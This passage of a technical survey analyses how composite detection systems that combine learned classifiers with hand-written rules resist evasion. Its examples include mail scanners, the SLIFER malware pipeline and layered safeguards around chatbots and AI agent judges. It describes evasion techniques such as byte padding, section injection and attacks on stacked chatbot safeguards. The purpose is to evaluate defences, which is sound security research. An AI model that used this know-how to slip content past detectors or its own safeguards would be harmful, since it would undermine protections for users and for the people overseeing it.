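# Robustness of systems that combine machine-learning models with expert-written rules

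## What a composite system is, and what it means to evade one

A composite system makes decisions that depend on at least one learned model and at least one rule-based tool written by experts. Virus scanners, spam filters and network monitors are common examples. Engineers fit a learned model's internal numbers to a large set of labelled cases, and nobody writes down the conditions it ends up applying. A rule is a condition that a person wrote, and an input either meets it or does not. Each model and each rule-based tool in the system is a component. The system's robustness is how hard an adversary has to work to get a harmful input past it. This can take more or less work than getting past any single component, depending largely on how the designers combined the components.

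Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, describe Facebook's defence against spam as a funnel of four layers. The layers check for automation, then fake or stolen accounts, then abnormal activity, and finally forbidden content. A single layer may combine several kinds of learned model with hand-written heuristics. In other systems, some inputs never reach a model. Network intrusion detection systems, which watch traffic for attacks, typically send anything that matches a known pattern down a separate branch that uses no machine learning.

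### A mail scanner as the running example

Take a company that scans every email attachment before delivery. Its scanner has four components:

- a signature engine, which compares the file with a list of signatures, meaning rules that match byte or text patterns of known attacks;
- a file-type router, which works out whether the file is a PDF, a Windows program or something else, and so decides which detector examines it;
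- a learned classifier, in one version for each file type, which estimates how likely the file is to be malicious;
- an allowlist of trusted senders and files, which lets an attachment through whatever the other components concluded.

The example is based on Gmail's scanner. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes how that scanner runs a fast signature scan, then routes files to specialised scanners. This order saves money because the most advanced detectors are too slow to run on every file. The example adds an allowlist, which corporate mail filters often have.

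Let $r(x)=1$ when a signature fires on attachment $x$, and $a(x)=1$ when the allowlist covers it. Let $k$ be the file type that the router picks, $s_k(x)$ the score from the classifier for that type, and $t_k$ the threshold for that score. The scanner blocks $x$ exactly when

$$a(x)=0 \quad\text{and}\quad \big(r(x)=1 \ \text{ or } \ s_k(x)\ge t_k\big).$$

### How a rule decides, and how a model does

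Many signature engines use YARA, a pattern-matching tool for malware. A YARA rule lists text strings or byte patterns and fires if a condition such as "pattern A or pattern B" holds. *SLIFER* (Ponte, Trizna and colleagues, 2024) describes an experimental Windows malware detector that puts about 2,700 such rules in front of three learned models. One of these models, a neural network called MalConv, takes in the first megabyte of a program and returns a probability that the program is malicious.

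The classifier outputs a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which the system raises an alarm. That choice determines both the detection rate (the share of malicious inputs flagged) and the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless inputs flagged). Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless attachments arrive. At a threshold of 0.9, the classifier flags 900 of the malicious files and 100 of the harmless ones, so the detection rate is 90% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%. At 0.7, it might flag 960 malicious and 1,000 harmless files, which raises the detection rate by six percentage points but produces ten times as many false alarms. Ponte and colleagues note that false alarms are very expensive to handle, which gives operators a reason to set thresholds high. However, a higher threshold makes evasion easier, because an attacker doesn't have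 to lower a malicious file's score as far to avoid an alarm.

Rules also fail in another way, because they cover only what somebody has already studied. The strictest kind of signature is a cryptographic hash, a fingerprint that a program computes from the whole file. It practically never fires on a harmless file, but changing a single bit defeats it. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of YARA Rules for Signature-Based Malware Detection and Classification*, Lockett (2021) ran a small test with 15 well-known malware samples and 15 recent ones. Exact hashes caught all 15 of the old samples and none of the new. YARA rules caught 12 old samples and 5 new ones. Fuzzy hashes, which compare files block by block and give a percentage of similarity, caught 5 and 4. The perfect score on old samples was almost guaranteed, because analysts had already catalogued those files, and the test included no harmless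 files, so it cannot give a false-alarm rate. Still, the drop from old to new samples is what one would expect if rules cover only known malware.

Learned classifiers exist largely to fill that gap. They can flag a variant that nobody has catalogued, because it shares statistical regularities with malware in the training data. This advantage fades as malware changes. Classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that somebody has altered, often only slightly, so that a model misclassifies them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an evasion attack as an attempt to produce such inputs.

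An evasive change to an image must be small enough that a person would still give the image its original label. Malware has no such limit because, as Nasr and colleagues point out, a file with 1,000 altered bytes is still valid malware if it still works. They count changed bytes anyway, as a measure of difficulty. Evasion cost is the general term for the least effort, in a stated unit such as bytes changed or queries made, needed to turn a detected input into one that passes. The choice of unit can change which attack appears harder. In a 2021 phishing-evasion contest that Apruzzese and colleagues analysed, the winning team made 320 queries and the third-placed entrant made 608. But the two-person winning team finished on day 42, partly because they waited to see how their rivals did, while the third-placed entrant worked alone and finished in 12 days.

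### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the target, including a model's parameters, and can compute which changes to the input lower the score fastest. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the target's internals, but can send queries and observe the answers. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. A black-box attacker can also use a transfer attack, creating an adversarial example against one model, often a substitute they built themselves, and then using it on another model or system.

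An attacker may have white-box access to one component of a composite system and only black-box access to the rest. Google had published Magika, a neural network that serves as one of Gmail's file-type routers, and at the time of the study was running the same parameters in production. Anyone could therefore download and study that router, but the scanners behind it remained hidden.

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence it faces. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) gives a formal version. Let $f$ be a malware detector and $g$ a second detector that looks for signs of tampering. An oblivious attack only has to make $f$ return "benign" for the modified program $z'$. An adaptive attack must also keep $g(z') \le \tau$, where $\tau$ is the second detector's threshold. If a signature engine replaces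 $g$, the attacker's problem has the same form, but a rule's output stays the same until the pattern is gone, whereas a score moves with each change and so guides the search.

### The file must still work

Most malware classifiers operate on a list of numbers that a feature extractor computes from the program $z$, written $\varphi(z)=x$. These numbers may record the functions the program calls or the permissions it asks for. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account of what this means for an attacker. In feature space, the attacker looks for a change $\delta$ to the numbers such that the classifier passes $x+\delta$. In problem space, the attacker needs an actual program with those features, and in general the extraction cannot be reversed to produce one. *Against All Odds* (2020) explains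 that an attacker also cannot change the bytes of a Windows program at will and expect it to keep working.

Suppose $\delta$ adds one harmless-looking function call. Inserting that call into a real app also adds parameters, supporting classes and imports, which change other features. The attacker's modified app is therefore at $x+\delta+\eta$, where $\eta$ stands for what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. These may raise or lower the score, and the attacker usually cannot compute them in advance.

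Pierazzi and colleagues set four constraints on a real attack. The attacker must be able to make the change automatically. The changed program must pass tests showing that it behaves as before. It must look plausible to a person who inspects it. It must also survive preprocessing that involves no machine learning, such as the removal of dead code. Expert-written tools fall under this last constraint. For example, one earlier attack only added entries to an Android app's manifest, the file that declares its permissions and parts, and a simple check for unused permissions would have removed them. They also proved that a solution in feature space is necessary for a real attack but not sufficient. It becomes sufficient if the attacker can realise any permitted change of features exactly, as with digital images, where the attacker can change every pixel freely.

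Researchers have often checked the behaviour constraint poorly. *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed ten earlier attacks on Android malware detectors and found that many produced apps that failed to build or no longer worked as intended. Evaluations had mostly relied on smoke tests, which confirm that an app installs and perhaps starts. Malicious code often runs invisibly in the background, so an app can pass a smoke test after losing the behaviour that made it malware. As a result, the published success rates were too high. *DroidBreaker* rates Pierazzi and colleagues' own attack low for the share of its apps that still function.

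Stricter tests compare a program's behaviour before and after modification. *Tarallo* (2025) ran each original and each modified program five times in a sandbox, an isolated environment for watching what a program does. In *PhantomCall* (2026), 147 of 1,706 modified malware samples (8.6%) failed the test of preserved behaviour. Against two of the target detectors, the main cause was that the modification had moved data in malware that reads its own file at fixed positions. *REPLICANT* (2026) defines evasion as altering malware so that a detector classifies it as harmless while the malware keeps its original behaviour.

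### Evading a component and evading the system

Component evasion means getting a wrong output from one component. End-to-end evasion means getting an input through the whole system that still does the harm the attacker wants. In the mail scanner, a file that brings $s_k(x)$ below $t_k$ has evaded the classifier, but a signature may still block it. A file that scores 0.99 reaches the inbox if the allowlist covers its sender. Component evasion is therefore not sufficient for end-to-end evasion, and not always necessary.

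The Gmail study reports evasion of both a single component and the whole system. Nasr and colleagues changed files in seven common formats, keeping each file valid and functional, and made one component, Magika, misidentify 90% of them by altering at most 13 bytes. To get a malicious PDF delivered, they also had to start from a sample that popular antivirus scanners did not flag, defeat an older rule-based tool for identifying file types, and deal with Gmail's rules on file extensions, which block some files outright and send others straight to a fixed scanner. They succeeded, and the PDF opened on a Linux desktop, though on other machines the victim might have had to repair the file name first. This shows that end-to-end evasion was possible in 2025, but not how often it would succeed, since the 90% figure applies only to Magika.

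In the reverse case, the system fails but the model does not. Apruzzese and colleagues cite an example from image recognition, an attack on the step that shrinks a picture before the model receives it. The shrunken picture has different content from the original, so the model can label what it receives correctly while the system is wrong about the original.

Outsiders can observe the gap between component and system in commercial products, but not its cause. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026) compares how well malware modified by several generators evaded EMBER, a widely used research classifier, and commercial antivirus products. Most of the ten leading products resisted well, some did less well, and certain products outside the ten let many of the samples through. Scano and colleagues cut detections by commercial scanners roughly in half. Vendors do not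 publish how their products combine rules and models, so these results alone are not enough to attribute the resistance to the rules. Older research helps little, because only 20% of the 88 papers on attacks and defences from 2019 to 2021 that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed included experiments on a real system.

### Ensembles, and the ways of joining components

An ensemble is a set of learned models that decide together. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a commercial phishing detector made up of image classifiers that each handle one task, such as recognising a logo or finding a login form. This detector is an ensemble but not a composite system, because all the parts that decide are learned. The distinction matters because learned models tend to share weaknesses. NIST cites several studies in which different models learned overlapping boundaries between classes, which helps an attack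 on one transfer to another. A signature has no learned boundary, so it is unlikely to have the same weaknesses. SLIFER without its YARA rules would be an ensemble. The border is not perfectly sharp, since one of SLIFER's models depends on features that experts designed, but those features only measure properties of the input and don't trigger a detection themselves.

Designers join rules and models in seven main ways:

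- In an OR combination, the system raises an alarm if any component does.
- In an AND combination, the system raises an alarm only if every component does.
- In a weighted score, each rule that fires and each model's output adds a weighted amount to a sum, and the system compares the sum with a threshold.
- An override is a component that can reverse the verdict of another.
- A router is a component that decides which detector examines an input.
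- In logical inference, the outputs of a model enter a set of written statements, such as "a stop sign has eight sides", and reasoning over the statements confirms or corrects the answer.
- A fixed limit on effects leaves the model's output as it is and restricts what can follow from it, for instance by opening every attachment in a viewer that cannot start programs.

The mail scanner uses three of these at once: its signature engine and classifier form an OR combination, a router precedes the classifier, and the allowlist is an override. Its formula doesn't specify what happens when a component crashes or cannot analyse a file. Fail-open is the policy of letting the input pass in that case. Ponte and colleagues chose it for SLIFER, where a file that crashes one component moves on to the next and counts as harmless if none can analyse it. The opposite policy raised far too many false alarms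 on ordinary software, but fail-open lets through any file that no component can analyse.

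## How the way of combining components changes the attacker's task

Suppose the mail scanner detects a malicious attachment $x_0$, and the attacker sets about changing it. Let $E_i$ be the set of harmful, still-working inputs that component $i$ passes. Let $c(x_0,x)$ be the effort of turning $x_0$ into $x$, for instance in bytes changed. The evasion cost of component $i$ is the cost of the cheapest file in $E_i$:

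$$C_i=\min_{x\in E_i} c(x_0,x).$$

If $E_i$ is empty, nothing harmful gets past the component and the cost is infinite.

### Evasion costs under OR and AND

A file gets through an OR combination only if every component passes it. The attacker therefore needs a file in the intersection of the sets. Any such file also belongs to each separate $E_i$, so it costs at least $C_i$:

$$E_{\text{OR}}=\bigcap_i E_i,\qquad C_{\text{OR}}\ge\max_i C_i.$$

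Adding a component to an OR combination never makes evasion easier, as long as the other components keep their thresholds. How much harder evasion becomes depends on how the changes needed to evade each component interact.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that changing one byte of the string a signature matches stops it from firing, and that appending 200 bytes of harmless-looking text brings the classifier's score below its threshold. If neither change interferes with the other, the attacker can make both and evade the system by altering or adding at most 201 bytes, so the signature adds at most one byte to the attacker's work. In general, $C_{\text{OR}}\le\sum_i C_i$ whenever the changes do not interfere with one another.

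Suppose the signature engine also has a rule that fires on any file with more than 100 appended bytes. Evading the signature engine alone still takes one byte, and evading the classifier alone still takes 200, but the attacker can no longer use padding to evade both together. If the next-smallest change that lowers the classifier's score enough is to rewrite 5,000 bytes of the program, evading the system takes about 5,000 bytes, far more than the 201 needed to evade the two components separately. Evasion would even be impossible if encryption were the only way to hide the string and the classifier flagged every encrypted file, because the attacker could evade each component alone but not both with the same file. The most useful rules in an OR combination are therefore those that fire on the changes an attacker makes to fool the model.

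Against an AND combination, the attacker only needs a file that any one component passes:

$$E_{\text{AND}}=\bigcup_i E_i,\qquad C_{\text{AND}}=\min_i C_i.$$

In the example, the attacker changes one byte and stops. It makes no difference how good the classifier is.

These figures assume an attacker who already knows which change takes the least effort. An attacker who sees only the final verdict has to search for that change. An OR combination makes the search harder, because evading the signature doesn't change the verdict while the classifier still raises the alarm. Under AND, the attacker sees at once when either component has been evaded. The OR bound also assumes that nothing can cancel an alarm, but the mail scanner's allowlist can. Its attacker therefore needs only the smaller of $C_{\text{OR}}$ and the effort of getting onto the allowlist.

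### A worked example

For example, a rule engine might detect 40% of malicious files with a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, and a classifier might detect 90% with a false-alarm rate of 1%. We assume that their errors are independent, meaning that an error by one on a file does not change the probability that the other errs on it.

The OR combination misses a malicious file only when both components miss it, which happens with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so it detects 94%. It flags a harmless file when either component does, so its false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.995 × 0.99, or about 1.5%. The AND combination detects 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% of malicious files, and its false-alarm rate is 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.005%. With 1,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless attachments, OR catches 940 malicious files and raises about 1,500 false alarms, while AND catches 360 malicious files and raises five false alarms.

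Then an attacker learns to modify files to fool the classifier 95% of the time, without changing anything the rules examine. The rules still catch 40% of the files, and the classifier catches 5% of the remaining 60%, so the OR combination's detection rate falls to 43%.

| System | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Detection rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 40% | 0.5% | 40% |
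| Classifier alone | 90% | 1% | 5% |
| OR | 94% | about 1.5% | 43% |
| AND | 36% | 0.005% | 2% |

The rules add only four percentage points to the classifier's detection rate on ordinary malware, but they supply nearly all the detection that remains under attack. An evaluation on ordinary malware alone would undervalue the rules and would not show that an attack could cut the system's detection rate by more than half.

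### The independence fallacy

The 94% figure comes from multiplying the two miss rates, which is valid only if the misses are independent. Assuming this without checking is the independence fallacy. The OR combination could detect anywhere from 90%, the same as the classifier alone, if the rules miss every file the classifier misses, to 100% if the rules catch all of those files.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact relation for two components that examine the same input. If they miss with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their misses, then

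$$P(\text{both miss})=p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

With $p_1=0.6$ and $p_2=0.1$, a correlation of 0.2 raises the joint miss rate from 6% to about 9%. OR detection falls to about 91%, so a correlation most people would call weak removes nearly three-quarters of the gain from adding the rules.

An attack can also sharply reduce detection while the components' errors stay independent. In the example, the attack raised the classifier's miss rate from 10% to 95% but left the correlation at zero, so both the 94% and the 43% detection rates equal one minus the product of the two components' miss rates. If the attacker also found a way to evade the rules in 95% of cases, OR detection would be $1-0.95^2$, just under 10%, with errors still independent. A low correlation on ordinary malware is useful, but each component's miss rate holds only for the kind of input on which it was measured.

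### The false-alarm budget

Suppose the operator can handle a false-alarm rate of 1% and no more. The classifier alone meets this limit, but the OR combination does not. The rules use up half the budget, so the classifier's own false-alarm rate $f$ has to satisfy

$$1-0.995\,(1-f)=0.01,$$

which gives $f\approx0.5\%$. To halve its false alarms, the operator has to raise the classifier's threshold, and the classifier then misses more malware. If its detection rate drops from 90% to 87%, the OR combination detects 1 − 0.6 × 0.13 = 92.2%. The gain from adding the rules has shrunk from 4 percentage points to 2.2. If the classifier's detection rate drops below 83.3%, the operator would catch more ordinary malware without the rules.

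The stricter threshold also makes the classifier easier to evade. In the earlier byte example, the attacker appended 200 bytes to fool the classifier and changed one to silence the signature. If 150 appended bytes are enough at the new threshold, evading the whole system takes at most 151 bytes, fewer than the 200 needed to evade the classifier alone at its old threshold. The inequality still holds when the components' thresholds are fixed. But operators usually fix the rate of false alarms they will tolerate instead, and an OR combination can then be easier to evade than one of its parts.

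A single noisy component can use up the whole false-alarm budget. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compares ways of combining detectors of AI-generated images. Taking the highest score from any detector, which works much like OR, gave an accuracy of 71.9%, 22.9 percentage points below a combination with learned weights. One detector had raised 396 false alarms, and all of them carried over to the combined system. Before adding a rule, an operator therefore needs to know how much it detects and how many false alarms it would add.

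### The argument for layered defence

Layered defence, also called defence in depth, places several protections against an attacker so that one can fail without letting the attack through. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance of getting past every layer as the product of the layers' miss rates, provided failures are independent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the example of ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. If their failures were independent, all ten would fail together one time in ten billion.

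*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) concludes from simplified models that relatively small increases in the number or quality of defences may hold off exponential increases in the number of independent attackers. This is plausible if the layers' miss rates multiply. When each layer misses 10% of attacks, for example, one more layer makes up for a tenfold increase in attackers.

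For a system that joins rules and a classifier, the argument needs four premises:

1. The rules and the classifier fail on different inputs.
2. They do not depend on the same features of the input, or on the same step that prepares it.
3. The operator can afford their combined false alarms.
4. The attacker does not know the rules.

Multiplying two detectors' miss rates can underestimate how often both miss the same file, because some files are hard for both. Suppose two detectors never miss the easy half of all malicious files, and each misses 20% of the hard half. Each has an overall miss rate of 10%, so multiplying the two rates gives a joint miss rate of 1%. Even if the detectors err independently within the hard half, the true joint rate is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 2%.

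*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) provides the best direct test of rules against learned components. It studies AI agents, which are programs built on language models that can run commands and change files. Yang tested 174 hand-written text-matching rules and four language models acting as judges on 1,119 proposed actions, 560 of which a system should block. The rules missed 13.4% of those 560 actions, and one of the judges missed 10.5%. If their misses were independent, 1.4% of the dangerous actions would get past both, and 1.3% did. For two judges that each missed 10.5%, independence would predict 1.1%, but 5.2% got past both. Misses overlapped about as much between judges from different vendors as between judges from the same vendor.

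This is good evidence that a rule engine complements a learned model better than a second learned model does. It doesn't prove independence, which Yang's own statistical test also failed to establish. On 558 risky scripts from another team, where the rules and the judges all missed most cases, the overlap between the rules and each judge was only about midway between independence and complete overlap. Low correlation also doesn't make a rule set good. On one of the three collections of actions, which covered cloud systems the rules weren't written for, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions.

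Improving the rules does not always improve the system. Yang added a pack of cloud rules that cut the rule engine's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, on a stricter count that treats sending an action to a human reviewer as a miss. But the pack caught nothing that any combination of three judges had missed, because the cases it caught were easy.

Evidence from other fields supports this. *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models* (2026) compares hand-written rules with a learned signal for finding mistakes in computer vision. The two had the same F1, a score that accounts for both missed mistakes and false alarms, but flagged different mistakes. In the image-detection study, the two detectors that shared an architecture disagreed on 14.1% of images, compared with an average of 34.2% across all pairs. Learned detectors of hidden backdoors in AI models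 also overlap heavily. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) reports average correlations above 0.6 between detectors, with some pairs close to 1.

Components that look different can still depend on the same thing. If one program unpacks compressed attachments for both the signature engine and the classifier, a file that defeats the unpacker may get past both. Safety engineers call this a common-cause failure. Suppose two barriers each fail once in 1,000 times, so that independent failures would coincide once in a million. If a single event disables both once in 10,000 times, they fail together about a hundred times more often than if their failures were independent. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on safety engineering at the Large Hadron Collider, makes the point that even a small common cause can account for most joint failures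 when the independent failure rates are low.

An attacker has a reason to look for that common cause, which makes it a bigger problem in security than in most engineering. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and diversity in security*, applied the probabilistic analysis of redundant systems to security and examined the role of independence between layers. Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2009), in *Evade Hard Multiple Classifier Systems*, modelled how combining classifiers can make evasion harder and tested two ways of doing so on spam. They later warned, according to Alotaibi and Ahmed's summary, that an attacker who targets a property shared by several classifiers can defeat them all with the effort of defeating one. The evasion cost $C_{\text{OR}}$ is then at its lower bound, $\max_i C_i$.

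*CivicShield* (2026), a design for protecting government chatbots, illustrates how hard it is to correct for this. The design multiplies the rates at which attacks bypass its layers, then concedes that the layers that rely on the meaning of a message tend to fail together. It therefore proposes the adjustment

$$P_{\text{correlated}}=P_{\text{independent}}^{\,1-\rho}\times P_{\text{worst layer}}^{\,\rho}.$$

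For two layers that each miss 10%, with $\rho=0.5$, this adjustment gives a joint miss rate of 3.2%. If $\rho$ is the ordinary correlation between the misses, the exact formula gives 5.5%. The adjusted rate is rightly higher than the 1% expected from independent misses, but it is still too low.

**False alarms.** The calculation above shows that a limit on false alarms can reduce the gain. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that combining components can also create new false alarms. They placed seven safeguards around a chatbot and sent it 100 harmless requests. The safeguards caused 60 different requests to be refused when tested one at a time and 83 when used together, including 23 that no safeguard had caused to be refused on its own. Two of the safeguards altered the chatbot's instructions or input, which changed what the others examined. A signature engine and a classifier that only read a file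 cannot affect each other in this way, so their combined false alarms are the harmless files that at least one of them flags. If a system rewrites the input, its false alarms need to be measured again after it is assembled.

### Attackers who know the rules

The premise that the attacker does not know the rules is the weakest of the four. A rule that matches a fixed pattern stops working once the attacker knows the pattern and can remove it without breaking the file. Often the attacker doesn't need to read the rules and can start from a file that existing scanners already miss, as in the Gmail study.

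One of the chatbot safeguards set a fixed limit on how improbable a stretch of text could be. It blocked every prompt that contained a well-known string of machine-generated gibberish, but none of 100 prompts that an attack program had built from fluent sentences. A filter like this still forces attackers to write fluent text, but they can do that with little effort.

The best-known warning about combining defences is *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017), in which He, Wei and colleagues tested whether several weak defences for image classifiers add up to a strong one. They combined three published detectors of adversarial examples by OR, so an image was flagged if any detector flagged it. Their adaptive attack searched for a small change to the image that fooled the classifier while keeping the highest of the three detectors' scores below the alarm level. They measured the change as the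 square root of the summed squared differences in pixel values, which were on a scale from 0 to 1. Fooling the undefended classifier took a change of 0.11. Fooling it along with all three detectors took 0.18, which was still invisible to a person and only slightly more than the strongest detector required alone.

The reason appears to be overlap between the sets $E_i$. Adversarial examples built against either of the two stronger detectors also fooled the weakest one 92% or 96% of the time, while examples built against the weakest fooled the others only 18% or 21% of the time. An attacker who had already fooled the stronger detectors therefore needed almost no extra effort to fool the weakest.

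He and colleagues also attacked feature squeezing, a defence that compares a classifier's output on an image with its outputs on a smoothed copy and on a copy with fewer colours. On handwritten digits, evading the whole scheme took an average change of 4.76, against 3.86 for colour reduction alone. On small colour photographs, the whole scheme took a smaller change than colour reduction alone, 0.601 against 0.945. This need not contradict the inequality for OR, for two reasons. Feature squeezing compares outputs, so it is not strictly an OR combination, and an attack program reports the smallest change it found, which may not be the smallest that exists. The measured changes are therefore upper limits on the smallest change needed, and a better attack can lower them.

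The 2017 result carries over to rules in some cases. The three detectors were all learned, so the attacker could calculate how each small change to the image would affect their scores. A signature doesn't allow this calculation. Colour reduction doesn't either, because rounding hides small changes, but the attacker in the feature squeezing work easily got around this by ignoring the colour-reduced copy while searching and then checking whether the result happened to pass. An attacker can treat a signature in the same way if the change that fools the classifier leaves the signature's pattern alone or happens to destroy it. This doesn't work if the change itself triggers a rule, as with the limit on padding.

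*ATHENA* (2020) proposed combining many weak defences, each a classifier trained on a differently transformed version of the same images, on the grounds that a large and varied enough collection would cover the gaps in each one. Later evidence indicates that adding a component usually helps, but that nobody can calculate by how much from tests of the components separately.

*A Few Large Shifts* (2025) pairs image classifiers with a detector of adversarial examples and tests them under an adaptive attack. A pair handles an attacked image if the classifier is right or the detector raises an alarm. One classifier was right on only 6.8% of attacked images, but with the detector it handled 77.4%, more than the 74.0% expected if the classifier and detector failed independently. Another was right on 55.9% and handled 83.1% with the detector, less than the expected 88.1%.

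Alotaibi and Ahmed found in experiments with chatbots that testing safeguards separately underestimated how many harmful requests would get through the combination. One safeguard, a separate model trained to recognise harmful requests, blocked almost everything, so they removed it to see how the other six worked together. They first attacked each of the six separately and counted the harmful requests that got past all of them, which suggested that 47% would get through the combination. When they attacked the assembled system directly, 57% got through. The best single safeguard had let through 65%, so adding the other five reduced the share getting through by about 7 percentage points, rather than the 17 suggested by the separate tests. The separate tests used a different prompt against each safeguard, whereas an attacker facing the assembled system needs one prompt that passes them all. A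 prompt that beats one safeguard may fail against another, and each safeguard may change what the next one receives, so separate tests can either underestimate or overestimate how many requests get through.

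## Rules and models that can each raise the alarm

SLIFER is an OR combination of signatures and learned models. Ponte and colleagues built it to resemble commercial antivirus products. Each file goes through four components, in this order:

- about 2,700 YARA signatures from five public collections;
- MalConv, the neural network that takes in the first megabyte of a program;
- GBDT-EMBER, a large set of decision trees that score features such as the file's headers, the functions it imports and how often each byte value occurs;
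- Nebula, a neural network that classifies behaviour, using a record of what the program does when an emulator (software that imitates Windows) runs it.

MalConv and GBDT-EMBER are static models, meaning that they examine a file without running it.

SLIFER stops at the first alarm, which saves time without changing the verdict, because one alarm is enough to flag a file. The signatures and static models each take a fraction of a second on average, while emulation takes two or three seconds. SLIFER averaged 0.2 seconds on malicious files, which an early component usually caught, and 6.3 seconds on harmless files, which had to go through all four components.

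### Detection and false alarms on ordinary malware

Ponte and colleagues tested SLIFER on two collections of files. The older one has about 5,000 malicious files from before 2018 and 3,500 harmless ones. The newer one, from April 2022, has 17,500 malicious files of seven types, such as ransomware and keyloggers, and 10,000 harmless ones. The table gives the results with each model's original threshold.

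| System | Detection, older files | False alarms, older files | Detection, 2022 files | False alarms, 2022 files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | 15% | 0.52% | 34% | 0.89% |
| MalConv | 78% | 2.0% | 74% | 4.8% |
| GBDT-EMBER | 91% | 0.41% | 75% | 0.28% |
| Nebula | 23% | 2.3% | 41% | 0.78% |
| SLIFER without Nebula | 94% | 2.5% | 88% | 5.8% |
| SLIFER | 94% | 4.1% | 89% | 6.4% |

If the four components had missed files independently, SLIFER would have detected about 97.5% of the 2022 malware. It detected 89%, so the components missed many of the same files. Their separate false-alarm rates on the 2022 files add up to 6.75%, barely more than the pipeline's 6.4%, so they raised few false alarms on the same files. This is roughly the opposite of the best case for an OR combination, which gains most when its components miss different files and raise false alarms on the same ones.

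SLIFER detected 14 percentage points more of the 2022 malware than GBDT-EMBER alone, but raised about 23 times as many false alarms. A fair comparison requires roughly equal false-alarm rates, so Ponte and colleagues used half of the files to find the thresholds that gave SLIFER the best F1, and set each single model to match SLIFER's false-alarm rate. On the remaining 2022 files, GBDT-EMBER alone detected 95% of the malware with a false-alarm rate of 7.1%, while SLIFER detected 92% with a rate of 6.1%. These figures show no clear advantage for SLIFER over its best component on ordinary malware, although Ponte and colleagues conclude that it outperforms single models.

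Nebula added little. With the original thresholds, it raised detection of keyloggers from 43% to 52% and of ransomware from 95% to 97%, and made no visible difference to the other five types.

### Rule sets have no threshold to raise

An operator can reduce a model's false alarms by raising its threshold, but must remove or rewrite a rule to reduce its false alarms. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, paired about 2,700 public rules with one static model at a time. The rules flagged roughly 0.9% of harmless files, so the system's false-alarm rate could not go below that, however strict the model's threshold was. Some of these false alarms were debatable because the files were "grayware", software that is unwanted but not clearly malicious. Others were for legitimate installers for Python programs.

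OBELISK, a later pipeline from the same group, avoids most of this problem. In *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) discarded every signature that fired on even one harmless training file. The remaining 236 signatures correctly classified about 13% of all test files and raised a negligible number of false alarms. If OBELISK's allowlist matched none of the test files, the signatures caught about 28% of the malware, compared with 34% for SLIFER's 2,700 rules on almost the same malware. The comparison is rough because the two rule sets date from different years, but it suggests that a designer can discard most of the rules and keep most of their detection.

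Public collections also contain rules that were not written to decide whether a file is malicious. In Lockett's small test, 22 of the 30 malicious files matched at least one YARA rule, but only 17 had matches strong enough to call the file malicious. One of the rules just identifies 32-bit Windows programs, so an OR combination that treated its matches as alarms would block a large share of ordinary software.

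### Why SLIFER lets crashing files through

SLIFER is fail-open mainly because its emulator is unreliable. Emulation failed on 39% of the older files and 45% of the 2022 files. The earlier components stop most of the malware before it reaches the emulator, so most of the files on which emulation fails are harmless.

On the 2022 files, treating every crash as an alarm would have raised detection from 89% to 96% and the false-alarm rate from 6.4% to 26%. On the older files, it would have raised detection from 94% to 97% and the false-alarm rate from 4.1% to 38%. At the 2022 rates, with 1,000 malicious and 100,000 harmless attachments as in the mail scanner example, this policy would catch 70 more malicious files but block 19,600 more harmless ones, which few operators would accept.

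The policy for files that crash a component can differ between components. Without Nebula, the pipeline failed on only 0.029% of the 2022 files, and treating those failures as alarms would have raised the false-alarm rate from 5.8% to 5.9%. A designer with similar files could block those that crash a static model but let through those that crash only the emulator. This would not have worked on the older files, where GBDT-EMBER's feature extractor failed on 5.4% and blocking on failure would have raised the false-alarm rate from 2.5% to 14%. Ponte and colleagues suggest leaving such files to several models like MalConv, which work on raw bytes and so have no feature extractor to crash.

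### An attack on one model, tested on the whole pipeline

Ponte and colleagues attacked SLIFER with GAMMA, a program that copies non-executable material, such as read-only data, from harmless programs into malware. The malware never executes this material, so it should behave as before. GAMMA chooses the material with a genetic algorithm, which tries many variants, keeps the ones that lower the model's score most and recombines them.

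In this transfer attack, GAMMA targeted only GBDT-EMBER, with up to 100 queries per file, on 1,000 malicious files from 2022 that GBDT-EMBER had detected. Injecting new sections, the blocks that make up a Windows program, got 388 of the files past GBDT-EMBER. Padding, which appends bytes to the end of a file, got 469 past it. Ponte and colleagues then ran these files through SLIFER and two reduced versions of it, all of which had detected every file in its original form.

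| System | Section injection: detected | The same, if crashes count as alarms | Padding: detected | The same, if crashes count as alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIFER | 86% | 93% | 87% | 95% |
| Without Nebula | 76% | 76% | 80% | 80% |
| Without signatures | 71% | 89% | 77% | 94% |

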